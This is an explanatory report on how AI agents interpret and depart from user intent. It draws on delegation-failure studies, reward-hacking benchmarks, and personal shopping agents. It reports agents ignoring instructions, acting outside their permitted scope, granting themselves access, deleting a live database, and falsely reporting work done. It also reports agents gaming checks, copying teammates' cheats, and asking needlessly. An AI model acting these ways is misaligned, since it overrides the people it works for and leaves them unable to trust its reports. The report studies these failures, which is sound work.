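The set-up made the task easier for the agents, though, because the instructions told them to ask about critical details and the simulated client had every answer. In Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench* (2026), agents had a tool for asking a person but had to decide when to use it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On changes to existing software, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Newer models may do better, but ordinary tests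 give developers little reason to train models to ask, because a lucky guess earns the same score as a good question.

Asking everything at the start doesn't solve the problem either. Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the data, but only 11% from the task description alone. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, however, clients revealed 69% of the requirements missing from their first message within the first quarter of the exchange. An agent can act on both findings by looking through the project first, then asking most of its questions, and stopping to ask again if it runs into something new.

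Agents also have to decide which questions are worth the user's time. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested this by trying out the possible answers. For each question, their system writes down two plausible answers, A and B, and generates three programs for each. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs and takes the result that at least two of the three programs agree on. It keeps the question only if

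result_A(x) ≠ result_B(x) for at least one input x

With GPT-5.5, this raised the share of necessary questions the agent asked from 15% to 37%. About half of its questions were still unnecessary or repeated.

The method would probably keep the question about number or text, because the two programs return different results. It would discard the question about how to find a priority's label, because a table and a chain of conditions give the same answer. That filter is sensible for most users, but a developer who has to maintain the code may care a great deal whether it uses a table or conditions, and needs to state that preference in writing because this system won't ask.

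In *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. The researchers trained a small model to ask only for information that affects the result and that users can realistically provide. A bakery owner, for example, can say what an order number should look like, but not which internal error the program has run into. The trained model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

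The owner's answer is also easy to lose, since a coding agent starts each session knowing only what the project's files contain. Writing the answer in the instruction file preserves it, but often without the reason for it. A census cited by Ghimire and Damian found that 74% of the directives in such files give no reason. No study here tested whether reasons help, but they could make an outdated rule easier to recognise. If the file says "Store order numbers as text because the till needs the leading zeros", anyone who replaces the till will know to check whether the rule still applies.

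## Long tasks handed to agents

An agent that works for several hours makes many choices that no written rule covers. The user is busy elsewhere and comes back to a result and the agent's own summary of how it did the work. To find out what goes wrong, Mittal and colleagues collected complaints from people who had delegated work to agents, then asked experienced users to judge each kind of failure.

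### From Reddit posts to 23 kinds of failure

The researchers gathered 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about coding tools, language models and agents. They defined a *delegation failure* as behaviour that departs from how the user expects the agent to carry out the task. Deleting files without asking is a delegation failure, but trying to fix a bug and not managing to is not. The definition suits the study of intent because an agent can complete a task and still go about it in a way the user didn't expect.

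One researcher screened posts until 120 had been found that described failures, and the team sorted these into categories. GPT-5.1 then looked for missing categories in samples of up to 10% of the posts, which added six, for a total of 23. When GPT-5.1 applied the finished list to every post, it found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 95 posts. Averaged over the categories, 95% of the failures it reported were real, but it found only 66% of those the researchers had identified. It may have missed a larger share in the full collection, because it had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts.

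Six categories bear most directly on intent, and together they make up 39% of the failures:

| What the agent does | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Told to fix two errors and touch nothing else, it rewrites much of the project |
| Departs from a plan the user accepted | 11.5% | Describes a clean-up step as optional, then wipes the live database |
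| Works outside the task | 7.5% | Told to stay in one folder, it edits the settings of another project |
| Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% | Uploads code changes that the user hasn't reviewed |
| Passes the check but misses the point | 1.9% | Marks support tickets as resolved before customers confirm it |
| Asks when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% | Keeps presenting its plan after the user has allowed the edits |

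The examples are simplified from posts, or from scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote using several posts.

Some of these failures break expectations nobody wrote down. The user whose code the agent uploaded had never forbidden the upload, but assumed the agent would wait for a review, as a human colleague probably would. A plan the user has accepted falls between such an expectation and an explicit instruction. The agent wrote it and the user may only have skimmed it, but it is often the most detailed record of what the user agreed to.

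The categories overlap, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The agent that left its folder also broke an explicit instruction, so its case could go in the first row. Another collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, sorts 3,607 reports from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News under different headings and labels 43.4% of them "overeagerness". Many of those would presumably fall under three or four of the categories above.

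Two other failure categories matter for anyone who reviews an agent's work. The most common category was an agent that kept running without making progress (15.4%), and in 10.3% of the failures the agent gave a false account of what it had done.

### Why shares of complaints are not failure rates

The 13.0% for ignored instructions does not mean that agents ignore instructions in 13% of tasks. Let *f* be how often a kind of failure happens per task, and *q* the chance that a user notices it, posts about it and the classifier finds the post. The share of complaints for one category is then

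share₁ = f₁q₁ / (f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + f₂₃q₂₃)

The shares don't depend on the number of tasks, so they would be the same if every kind of failure became ten times rarer. They do depend on how visible and annoying each failure is, as well as how often it happens. Suppose agents ignore instructions and game their checks equally often, but users post about one in 20 ignored instructions and only one in 100 gamed checks. Ignored instructions would then get five times as many complaints. The actual ratio on Reddit is about seven to one, so a difference in visibility could explain most of it.

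The topics a community discusses also affect how many failures its members report. The community for Claude users supplied 28% of all the posts but 46% of those describing failures. A community for people who run models on their own computers supplied 30% of the posts and 13% of those describing failures. People who post about hardware or new releases have less occasion to complain about delegated work, so this difference hardly shows that Claude fails more often than a small model on a home computer.

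### What users remember and what they would notice

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026 to estimate how common the failures are. Most used agents at least daily, and nearly half worked in software engineering. Participants first described a time when an agent had let them down. Each then read a scenario of about 150 words for each of five of the 23 categories, and said whether they had experienced that failure, how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Those who hadn't experienced a failure had to imagine it to answer the last two questions.

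Only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific delegation failure at the start, and their accounts covered 14 categories. Once shown the scenarios, participants between them reported having experienced every category. Excessive flattery or apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The number of people who had experienced a failure had essentially no correlation with how often people recalled it (−0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1) or with its rank on Reddit (0.03).

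The opening question asked for only one experience, which makes the gap in coverage less surprising. If all 23 categories were equally likely to come to mind and each account contained one, 36 accounts would still miss about five categories on average. People may also not think of flattery when someone asks what went wrong, and a vivid scenario could persuade some of them that they had seen a failure when they had not. Still, a company that wants to know whether an agent respects its staff's wishes would probably learn more by asking about specific failures than by asking how things have been going.

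These users considered the more serious failures harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the categories. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness and exposing private information scored 4.14, while asking the user unnecessarily scored 1.93.

This pattern may partly reflect people imagining failures they had never experienced. In 178 of the 365 judgments, the person had not experienced the failure, and such people tended to rate failures as more serious and less noticeable than people who had. An unfamiliar failure could therefore seem serious and well hidden even if it is easy to spot. For example, only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of information had seen it happen, so its score is nearly all guesswork. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the survey may also miss the best-hidden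 cases of every kind.

Seriousness ratings also leave out much of the work that failures create for users. After finding that an agent had gone beyond its task, one participant discarded all of the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure only "slightly serious".

### Fewer broken instructions, more stalled runs

Over the 18 months of posts, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of the total. This group includes poor plans and plans the agent failed to update. The share for runs that stalled, wasted resources or stopped too early rose by an average of 0.60 percentage points a month, though less steadily.

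Agents may have become better at following instructions, or users may have given them larger tasks, which have more chances to stall. The shares alone can't show which happened, because they have to add up to 100%. They would have changed in the same way if complaints about instructions and plans fell by 43% while other complaints stayed as common as before, or if all other complaints grew by 76% while complaints about instructions and plans stayed the same.

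Mittal and colleagues suggest that both happened, with better instruction-following encouraging people to delegate more. Each part has some support. In the coding experiments described earlier, recent agents nearly always obeyed a written rule. Mittal and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of Claude Code interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. People were delegating more often, though they may not have been handing over bigger jobs. The fall could also have other explanations, such as growth in the communities that complain most about stalled runs, or people no longer bothering to post about a familiar problem. But it was steady enough that some real improvement seems likely.

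If agents are simply getting better at following instructions, the failures that remain in more capable agents should mostly involve things the instructions don't cover, such as when to stop, how much to spend and when to ask the user. Users could then prevent many of these failures by adding these things to the instructions. One survey participant already sets explicit limits on time and repeated attempts.

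Longer tasks can cancel out an agent's improvement. Suppose each of an agent's decisions has an independent 1% chance of going against the user's wishes, and a task involves 50 decisions. The chance that at least one goes against the user's wishes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a better agent halves the error rate but the user gives it tasks four times as long, the chance rises to 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The user would have more to correct after each task, on average, even though the agent had improved.

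### Passing the check and missing the point

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Only 4 of the 17 people who rated this failure said they had experienced it, but others may have missed it, since users have little reason to look further when an agent passes the check. Because AI judges can miss it too, Efroni plants detectable shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can count how often agents take them.

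The broadest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs.

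Cheating here covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is closer to taking a consequential step without asking than to gaming a test, so the tracker measures something broader than the 1.9% category on Reddit.

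An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. For a user who needs the one bad kind of task, the first model would cheat every time and the second 4% of the time. The averages are also uncertain. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% average as Fable, so the order of the best few models could change with more tests. Uncertainty of this size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

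The scenarios are not a sample of people's everyday work, so 0.8% is not the chance that Astra will cheat on a bakery's ordering system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that fixed tests, monitoring of real use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour all have limitations. It warns, for example, that models may recognise fixed tests as tests.

A low score also may not hold on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and chained some of the tasks together to imitate longer jobs. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains manageable. If so, an agent with a good record on small jobs could start to cheat when its user gives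 it larger ones.

Simple changes to the testing environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without making the agents less successful. This implies that the cheating rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Users can often do something similar, such as preventing an agent from editing the tests used to check its code.

An agent's score when working alone may also be a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In one result, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

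Some of these agents may have been following the rules as they understood them. In the experiment where 33% cheated without having seen any teammate's work, the agents' instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. An agent could take that to be what the user wants. But 34% also cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, which is harder to excuse.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), based on cybersecurity tests, that more capable agents could do more damage even if they cheat no more often. AISI expects that they could find methods that are harder to detect and cause more harm when they work. It says its counts of cheating are already lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the agents' logs may miss some cases.

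### Regretting a task that succeeded

*Assistant or Actor?*, the study of students who regretted unauthorised actions by an agent that had otherwise succeeded, calls their reaction *delegation regret*. The 20 students, all computer science undergraduates, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks and rated each from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
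| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. Yet the task was to draft and send an email, and at least one student had told the agent to send it once it was written. That student still wanted to review it first because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The agent literally had permission to send the email, but it broke a limit the student had not stated and may not have thought of until the email had gone.

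The study can't fully settle which, because the students gave these ratings afterwards. But before the session, 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns, so they had at least a general wish for control from the start. The quality of the email may also explain part of the regret, since the email had the lowest rating for success.

The researchers argue that concern depends more on whether an action is irreversible and visible to others than on how high the stakes are. Their evidence is that the assignment check had the highest stakes but caused little concern. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and submitted nothing. Students might have objected just as strongly if it had handed in their coursework. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways.

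The students had a smaller surprise with the schedule, when the agent saved a file without telling them. Eight of them mentioned it, and one complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file. A line in the agent's reply would probably be enough for a harmless step like this, but for the email the students wanted a *checkpoint*, a point where an agent must stop and get the person's decision before continuing.

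### Reviewing hours of work

A user can check one email in a minute, but a long agent run has too many steps to check each one this way. If an agent takes 200 actions and the user spends 15 seconds on each, the review takes 50 minutes. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions and found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

Most people will therefore be tempted to rely on the agent's summary, which is a poor basis for review if agents sometimes report work they haven't done. In one of the scenarios, an agent said it had created a document and updated three others, but the new document was empty and the others were unchanged. The full log of a run is more trustworthy, but it lists events in order without connecting them to the user's request, so the reader has to work out which ones matter.

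*Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases. This is a good argument for having a separate program read the whole log while the user concentrates on a few decisions, although a list of known incidents can't include those that nobody detected.

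Each review also becomes less likely to find a problem as agents improve. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, a user who checks 50 runs has only a 33% chance of finding at least one case, assuming they recognize cheating whenever they see it. A 95% chance would require checking about 370 runs. A user who finds nothing in 50 reviews may reasonably stop looking, and would then be unlikely to notice if harder tasks made the agent less reliable.

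Mittal and colleagues propose, but did not test, letting users preview a whole run before it starts, grouping the agent's actions by goal while it works, and backing up its final report with screenshots or short videos. Their participants described more ordinary methods. Changing the instructions was the most common, at 36% of the longer-term remedies. People who had experienced a failure leaned towards better instructions and more manual checking, while those who had only imagined one more often suggested restricting the agent's permissions.

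Restrictions deserve more attention than the experienced users gave them, at least for steps that are hard to undo. *Assistant or Actor?* mentions a principle from the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, that software should weigh the expected cost of acting against the cost of deferring to the user. In its simplest form, an agent should stop and ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the user would object, L is the time needed to repair the damage, and c is the time the question takes. Suppose a question costs two minutes and there is a 2% chance of an objection. Renaming a file that takes five minutes to restore has an expected cost of 0.1 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. Deleting customer records that would take 100 hours to rebuild has an expected cost of 120 minutes, so it should ask. Even if a more capable agent cut the chance of an objection to 0.1%, the expected cost would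 be six minutes and the question would still be worthwhile.

The rule works only if the agent recognises a risky step and stops. In the scenario with the live database, the agent had just told the user that it would do nothing destructive without asking. A user who withholds permission to delete live data doesn't have to rely on such a promise, as long as the agent can't grant itself that permission. In another scenario, an agent that was supposed to stay inside one folder gave itself access to a settings file outside that folder and overwrote it.

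## Personal agents that buy, book and send messages

A programmer can keep a coding agent away from a live database, but a personal agent is useful mainly because it has access to its user's inbox, calendar and payment cards. OpenAI and Meta launched such agents in September 2026, and both ask for the user's approval before a purchase. This approval step protects the user's money fairly well, but the agent has made most of its choices by the time it asks, and a message can commit the user to something without any payment.

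### What Dots and Muse can do

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as always-on agents "built to handle everything". According to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns the user's preferences from feedback. Dots also start work that nobody requested. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. When an agent starts a task on its own, there is no request to compare the result with, so the approval may be the only record of what the user wanted.

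Meta's Muse can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) says it can also order groceries and call customer service. In October, *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Muse would soon place orders at online shops that use Shopify's software.

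Both companies divide the user's permission into parts. Muse has separate permissions for connecting a shop, reading an inbox and authorising a purchase. Meta says every purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a Dot may do on its own and can add Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

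For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's help pages list four answers to a request for approval: deny it, allow it once, allow it along with future low-risk actions, or always allow actions of that kind. The last option is available only for some personal accounts the user has explicitly connected, and not for actions that need an additional safety review. A user who chooses either of the last two options approves some future actions before seeing them.

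### One purchase from request to payment

Suppose the owner of a bakery in the US tells a Dot, "Find a new mixer for the shop and order it. Nothing too expensive." A purchase might go like this:

1. The agent decides what kind of mixer the shop needs. It could look for the old model in the owner's receipts, or it could assume a countertop machine because those are the most common.
2. It turns "nothing too expensive" into a number, say $700.
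3. It chooses where to look. Some retailers ban AI agents, so the shop with the best offer may be missing from the search.
4. It cuts 40 mixers down to three, which means deciding how much capacity, noise, price and reviews matter.
5. It picks one for $640, along with a colour, a delivery date and perhaps an extended warranty.
6. It stops for approval. The owner reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan.

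The last step follows the ChatGPT Wallet process described in Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). The Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for Pro subscribers in the US, gives the agent a payment token instead of the card details. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase.

The owner will probably notice a wrong colour at step 6. They are less likely to learn that a $660 mixer holds twice as much dough, because the agent discarded it at step 4 and they would have to repeat the search to compare the two. The scan establishes who approved the purchase, which is useful against thieves, but it doesn't show whether that person read the order.

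One approval can also cover many choices, and small mismatches add up. If each of the 40 items in a grocery basket has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole basket has only about a 13% chance of being right, yet the user gives a single approval for the total.

Two questions at the start, about the amount of dough and the maximum price, would settle the most expensive choices in under a minute. OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT agent, a separate product, to avoid vague prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." The advice is sensible, but it doesn't quite match how the company advertises Dots.

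### What can sway the agent's choice

The owner can't tell from one order whether the agent picked the $640 mixer on its merits, because it came first on the page, or because the seller had labelled it a best seller. To separate these influences, a tester has to show the agent the same products many times and randomly change their order and labels. With eight equally good mixers, an agent with no preference for any position would buy the one at the top left in 12.5% of trials. If an agent bought that one in 30% of trials, position would account for the extra 17.5 percentage points, because each mixer would have appeared there about equally often. Running the same trials with another model would show whether order and labels affect it differently.

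A bias this large would matter more in an agent than in one shopper. Human shoppers also favour some positions and labels, but their preferences differ. If one model shopped for everyone in this example, the seller in the top-left position would get 2.4 times its fair share of sales, and no buyer would have reason to suspect it.

Persuasive messages can lead an agent into bad trades. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which an agent ran a small shop for a month. Customers easily talked it into discounts they were not entitled to. It also invented payment details and priced some goods below cost. The agent was selling, so the trial is only indirect evidence about buying agents, but they read text from sellers who have just as much interest in persuading them.

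The choice of model can also cost the user money. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which agents negotiated with each other and consumers with weaker models could end up at a systematic financial disadvantage. A user may never discover this, because they don't see the price a stronger agent would have negotiated. Even an honest and capable agent can choose badly if it doesn't know what the user cares about.

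### Commitments without a payment

Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had a standing setting that let Meta's Muse answer messages about a keyboard he was offering on Facebook Marketplace. In late September, Muse used the setting to arrange for a buyer to collect the keyboard from Robb's building, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian. Muse's reply suggested that Robb was at home, but he was away and didn't know about the visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Meta's purchase approval would not have helped Robb, because he was selling.

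Robb had expected Muse to ask again before anyone came. Many people would also want to be asked, because "Come at six" promises that the seller will be there, while answering "Is it still available?" only gives the buyer a fact. Muse apparently treated both as replies. The permission was for a type of action, sending messages, but Robb seems to have cared about what a message would commit him to.

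Little was lost in this case, and a single incident can't show how often Muse oversteps. But the same gap exists for any agent that writes to other people. The bakery's owner, for example, might let an agent answer customers' questions and find that it has promised a wedding cake for a day when the shop is closed.

### Which tasks people want to hand over

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults about such limits between April and July 2026, before either agent was available. The survey had 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario per area. This gave 2,601 judgments in total but an average of fewer than 60 per scenario, so the results are more reliable for areas than for particular tasks.

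For each scenario, respondents said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to the entire amount (4). They also said what they would pay for an automated version. One respondent answered $200,000, so the table gives medians.

| Area | How much the AI should do (mean, 0–4) | One-off payment (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
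| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

Respondents chose the entire amount in 15% of judgments and none in 16%. The share choosing the entire amount was highest in communication, at 25.3%. The students in *Assistant or Actor?*, by contrast, all objected when an agent sent an email without showing it to them. Both findings can be true, because someone can want an agent to handle their correspondence in principle and still want to read what it has written. The survey also asked people to imagine an AI that could do the task completely, while the students had just seen an email they thought only moderately good.

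How much people would pay for an agent is a poor guide to what they want to delegate. They most wanted to delegate travel but would pay little for help with it, perhaps because booking sites are already free. They would pay the most for help with work, although they wanted less automation there.

The sample probably leans towards people who like AI. Everyone had used it before, 62% viewed it positively, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. The wider public may be more cautious. Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

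### Doing the work, leading it and having the last word

Wheeler and colleagues argue that people make several judgments about a task: how much of the work the AI should carry out, how closely they should work with it, who should lead, and who should have final authority. Surveys often place tasks on a single scale from fully human to fully automated. For a condition-adjustment task, one respondent wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". This person would give the agent nearly all the work and keep the power to stop it. Another wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but get their approval before confirming one, which is the arrangement Robb thought he had.

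The ratings support part of this argument. Wheeler and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for each person having answered nine times and adjusts for the area of life and people's backgrounds. For two otherwise similar judgments, the expected difference in how much the AI should do was

0.473 × trust + 0.200 × AI leadership + 0.164 × prior use + 0.074 × savings − 0.077 × lost fulfilment

where each term is the difference between the two judgments on that question. Prior use is 1 if the person had already used AI for the task and 0 otherwise, and the other questions had five-point scales. People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more. The amount of collaboration they thought necessary made no detectable difference (0.012).

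However, people were asked how much collaboration the task would need to succeed, not how much they would like. A person might enjoy planning a holiday with an AI that could do it alone. The missing association is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that wanting to be involved and wanting automation are separate.

Respondents' own descriptions suggest that the two wishes compete to some extent. One researcher sorted 2,156 written answers by what people asked for. People asked for help or collaboration in 53% of the answers where they wanted the AI to carry out the task itself, compared with 78% of the other answers (calculated from the published percentages). Still, over half of the people who wanted the AI to act also wanted to take part in some way, which a single scale would not show.

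There was no rating question about final authority, so the only evidence on it comes from these written answers. Just 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Wheeler and colleagues write that participants "often" favoured such an arrangement, which seems too strong for such a low figure. But participants were asked only how the AI should do the task, and they may not have mentioned approval because they took it for granted, as Robb presumably did until the buyer turned up.

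### When doing the task is part of the point

The regression also shows that people who worried about losing fulfilment wanted less automation. The survey asked how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the whole activity. On the scale for how much they wanted the AI to do, people who were "extremely" worried scored about 0.31 points lower than people who were "not at all" worried, a difference of four steps in worry. This equals the gap between travel and household tasks in the table. A four-step difference in trust went with a difference of about 1.9 points, so fulfilment matters much less than trust. Per step, it matters about as much as saving money.

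Users may want to do some tasks themselves because they enjoy them, and inspecting the result cannot reveal this part of their intent. If a bakery owner enjoys choosing fruit at the market on Saturdays, an agent that orders the same fruit has delivered what the owner asked for but removed the reason they liked the job. The owner may not notice until some weeks later. An agent could avoid this by asking whether the user likes doing a task before offering to take it over permanently.

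The survey can't show that the fear of losing fulfilment causes people to refuse automation. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI writing their poems might report both that fear and a low willingness to automate because of that dislike. Adjusting for other factors can also hide real influences. Privacy concern had no detectable association with automation (0.003) once the model included trust, but people who fear for their data may trust an agent less because of that fear. The result therefore doesn't mean that a company can ignore privacy when deciding what an agent may read.

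Wheeler and colleagues summarise a survey in which Shao and colleagues asked workers about 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. The workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

The experts' answers don't show that those workers were wrong, because what a system can do without a person doesn't determine which work a person wants to keep. Workers may also be thinking about who gets blamed for a mistake or whether their job will survive. The two surveys' results are fairly consistent. In both, people wanted AI to do much of the work but didn't want to give up their own role. In the newer one, they trusted a team of a person and an AI (3.43 out of 5) more than an AI alone (3.02).

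### Approvals that nobody reads

People may not act in line with what they say they want from an agent once it is asking them for permission all day. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) argues that the person reviewing an always-on agent wears out within an hour. A diagram shows someone who reads the requests at first and is just clicking after two hours. The times are a design firm's illustration, not measurements, but the concern is plausible because someone who has approved 30 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

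The closest measured evidence comes from the experiment by Tao and colleagues, in which nearly a third of the students who judged suggestions one at a time accepted them all, including the flawed ones. They had only eight decisions to make, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Some people seem to approve everything from the start, and sending them fewer requests would not change that.

If fatigue is the problem, users should catch fewer bad requests as the day goes on. A company could test this by planting harmless but obviously wrong requests, such as an order for 400 mixers, at random points in a working day. It could then compare how many users reject early and late. If users miss as many in the first ten minutes as in the second hour, tiredness isn't the problem, and the company should change what each request looks like instead of how many there are.

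Making people think before they approve can help, but the written reasons that Tao and colleagues required took time. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced overreliance on AI but were less pleasant to use. Explanations are less reliable. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations could make people follow an AI's recommendations more often without making their joint decisions more accurate.

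Users can also catch more bad actions when the agent asks less often, provided it asks about the right ones. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day, and the user reads ten and approves the rest without reading them. If the bad requests are spread evenly, the user can catch at most 25% of them. If the agent instead asks about only eight actions, which include 80% of the bad ones, a user who reads all eight can catch 80%. The remaining 20% go ahead without review, so they should be easy to undo.

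AI Guild Blue proposes sorting actions by what is at stake and whether they are reversible. The bakery examples are added here:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Act, and offer an undo button (move a calendar entry) | Report in a summary the user reads later (order a mixer with free returns) |
| Irreversible | Apply a rule set in advance (buy a $12 non-refundable ticket) | Ask a person and wait (email every customer) |

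This looks like a better use of the user's attention than the same prompt for every action, but the difficult part is sorting the actions. A message arranging a pickup appears to belong in the top left, since it costs nothing and the agent can send a correction, but it belongs at the bottom once the buyer has set out. An agent that classifies actions by type, as Muse seems to have done with Robb's messages, would get this wrong no matter how carefully the user had filled in the settings.

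### How high to set a spending limit

Spending limits are easier to apply because a price is a number. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) defines such a limit as the level above which an agent or employee needs a person's approval. In its example, an agent with a $20,000 limit has to pause before buying $25,000 of television advertising.

The rule described earlier, that an agent should ask when the chance of an objection times the loss exceeds the cost of asking, also gives a way to choose the limit. If a mistaken purchase wastes its full price, the agent should ask about anything that costs more than

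limit = cost of asking / chance of an objection

Suppose answering a question takes the owner a minute, they value their time at $30 an hour, and they would object to 2% of purchases. Each question then costs $0.50 of their time, so the limit for buying without asking is $0.50 / 0.02, or $25. After a vague request, the owner might object to 20% of purchases, and the limit should drop to $2.50. A fixed limit therefore suits routine orders, such as the usual flour, much better than vague requests, such as "a new mixer, nothing too expensive".

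Price is also a crude measure of loss. If the $640 mixer can be returned for $20 in postage and time, buying the wrong one costs the same as buying a non-refundable $20 ticket for the wrong day, yet a $25 limit stops only the mixer. Limits on single purchases also don't control total spending. An agent with Rijo's $20,000 limit could make twelve purchases of $19,000 and spend $228,000 without a pause. A weekly limit on total spending would prevent this.

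Both companies currently require approval for each purchase, so these limits will matter more if agents can buy without it. Steele reports that OpenAI wants agents to eventually have more control over purchases. The bakery's owner might then let a Dot reorder up to $200 of flour a week from the usual supplier, but require it to ask before buying anything non-refundable or promising a customer a date.

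## Published rules for how a model should read a request

A bakery owner can tell an agent to ask before promising a customer a date for an order, but nobody can write a rule for every situation. Where the user has left something open, the model relies on its training. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how they want their models to interpret requests. The two companies agree on most everyday cases, but how much either document shapes what the models do is much less certain.

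### What the two companies ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly explains the values behind the behaviour the company wants and leaves Claude to judge particular cases. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to read and treats it as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains more individual rules, many with examples of a good and a bad reply. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wrote the rules mainly for people, partly so they can tell whether a behaviour is a bug or intended.

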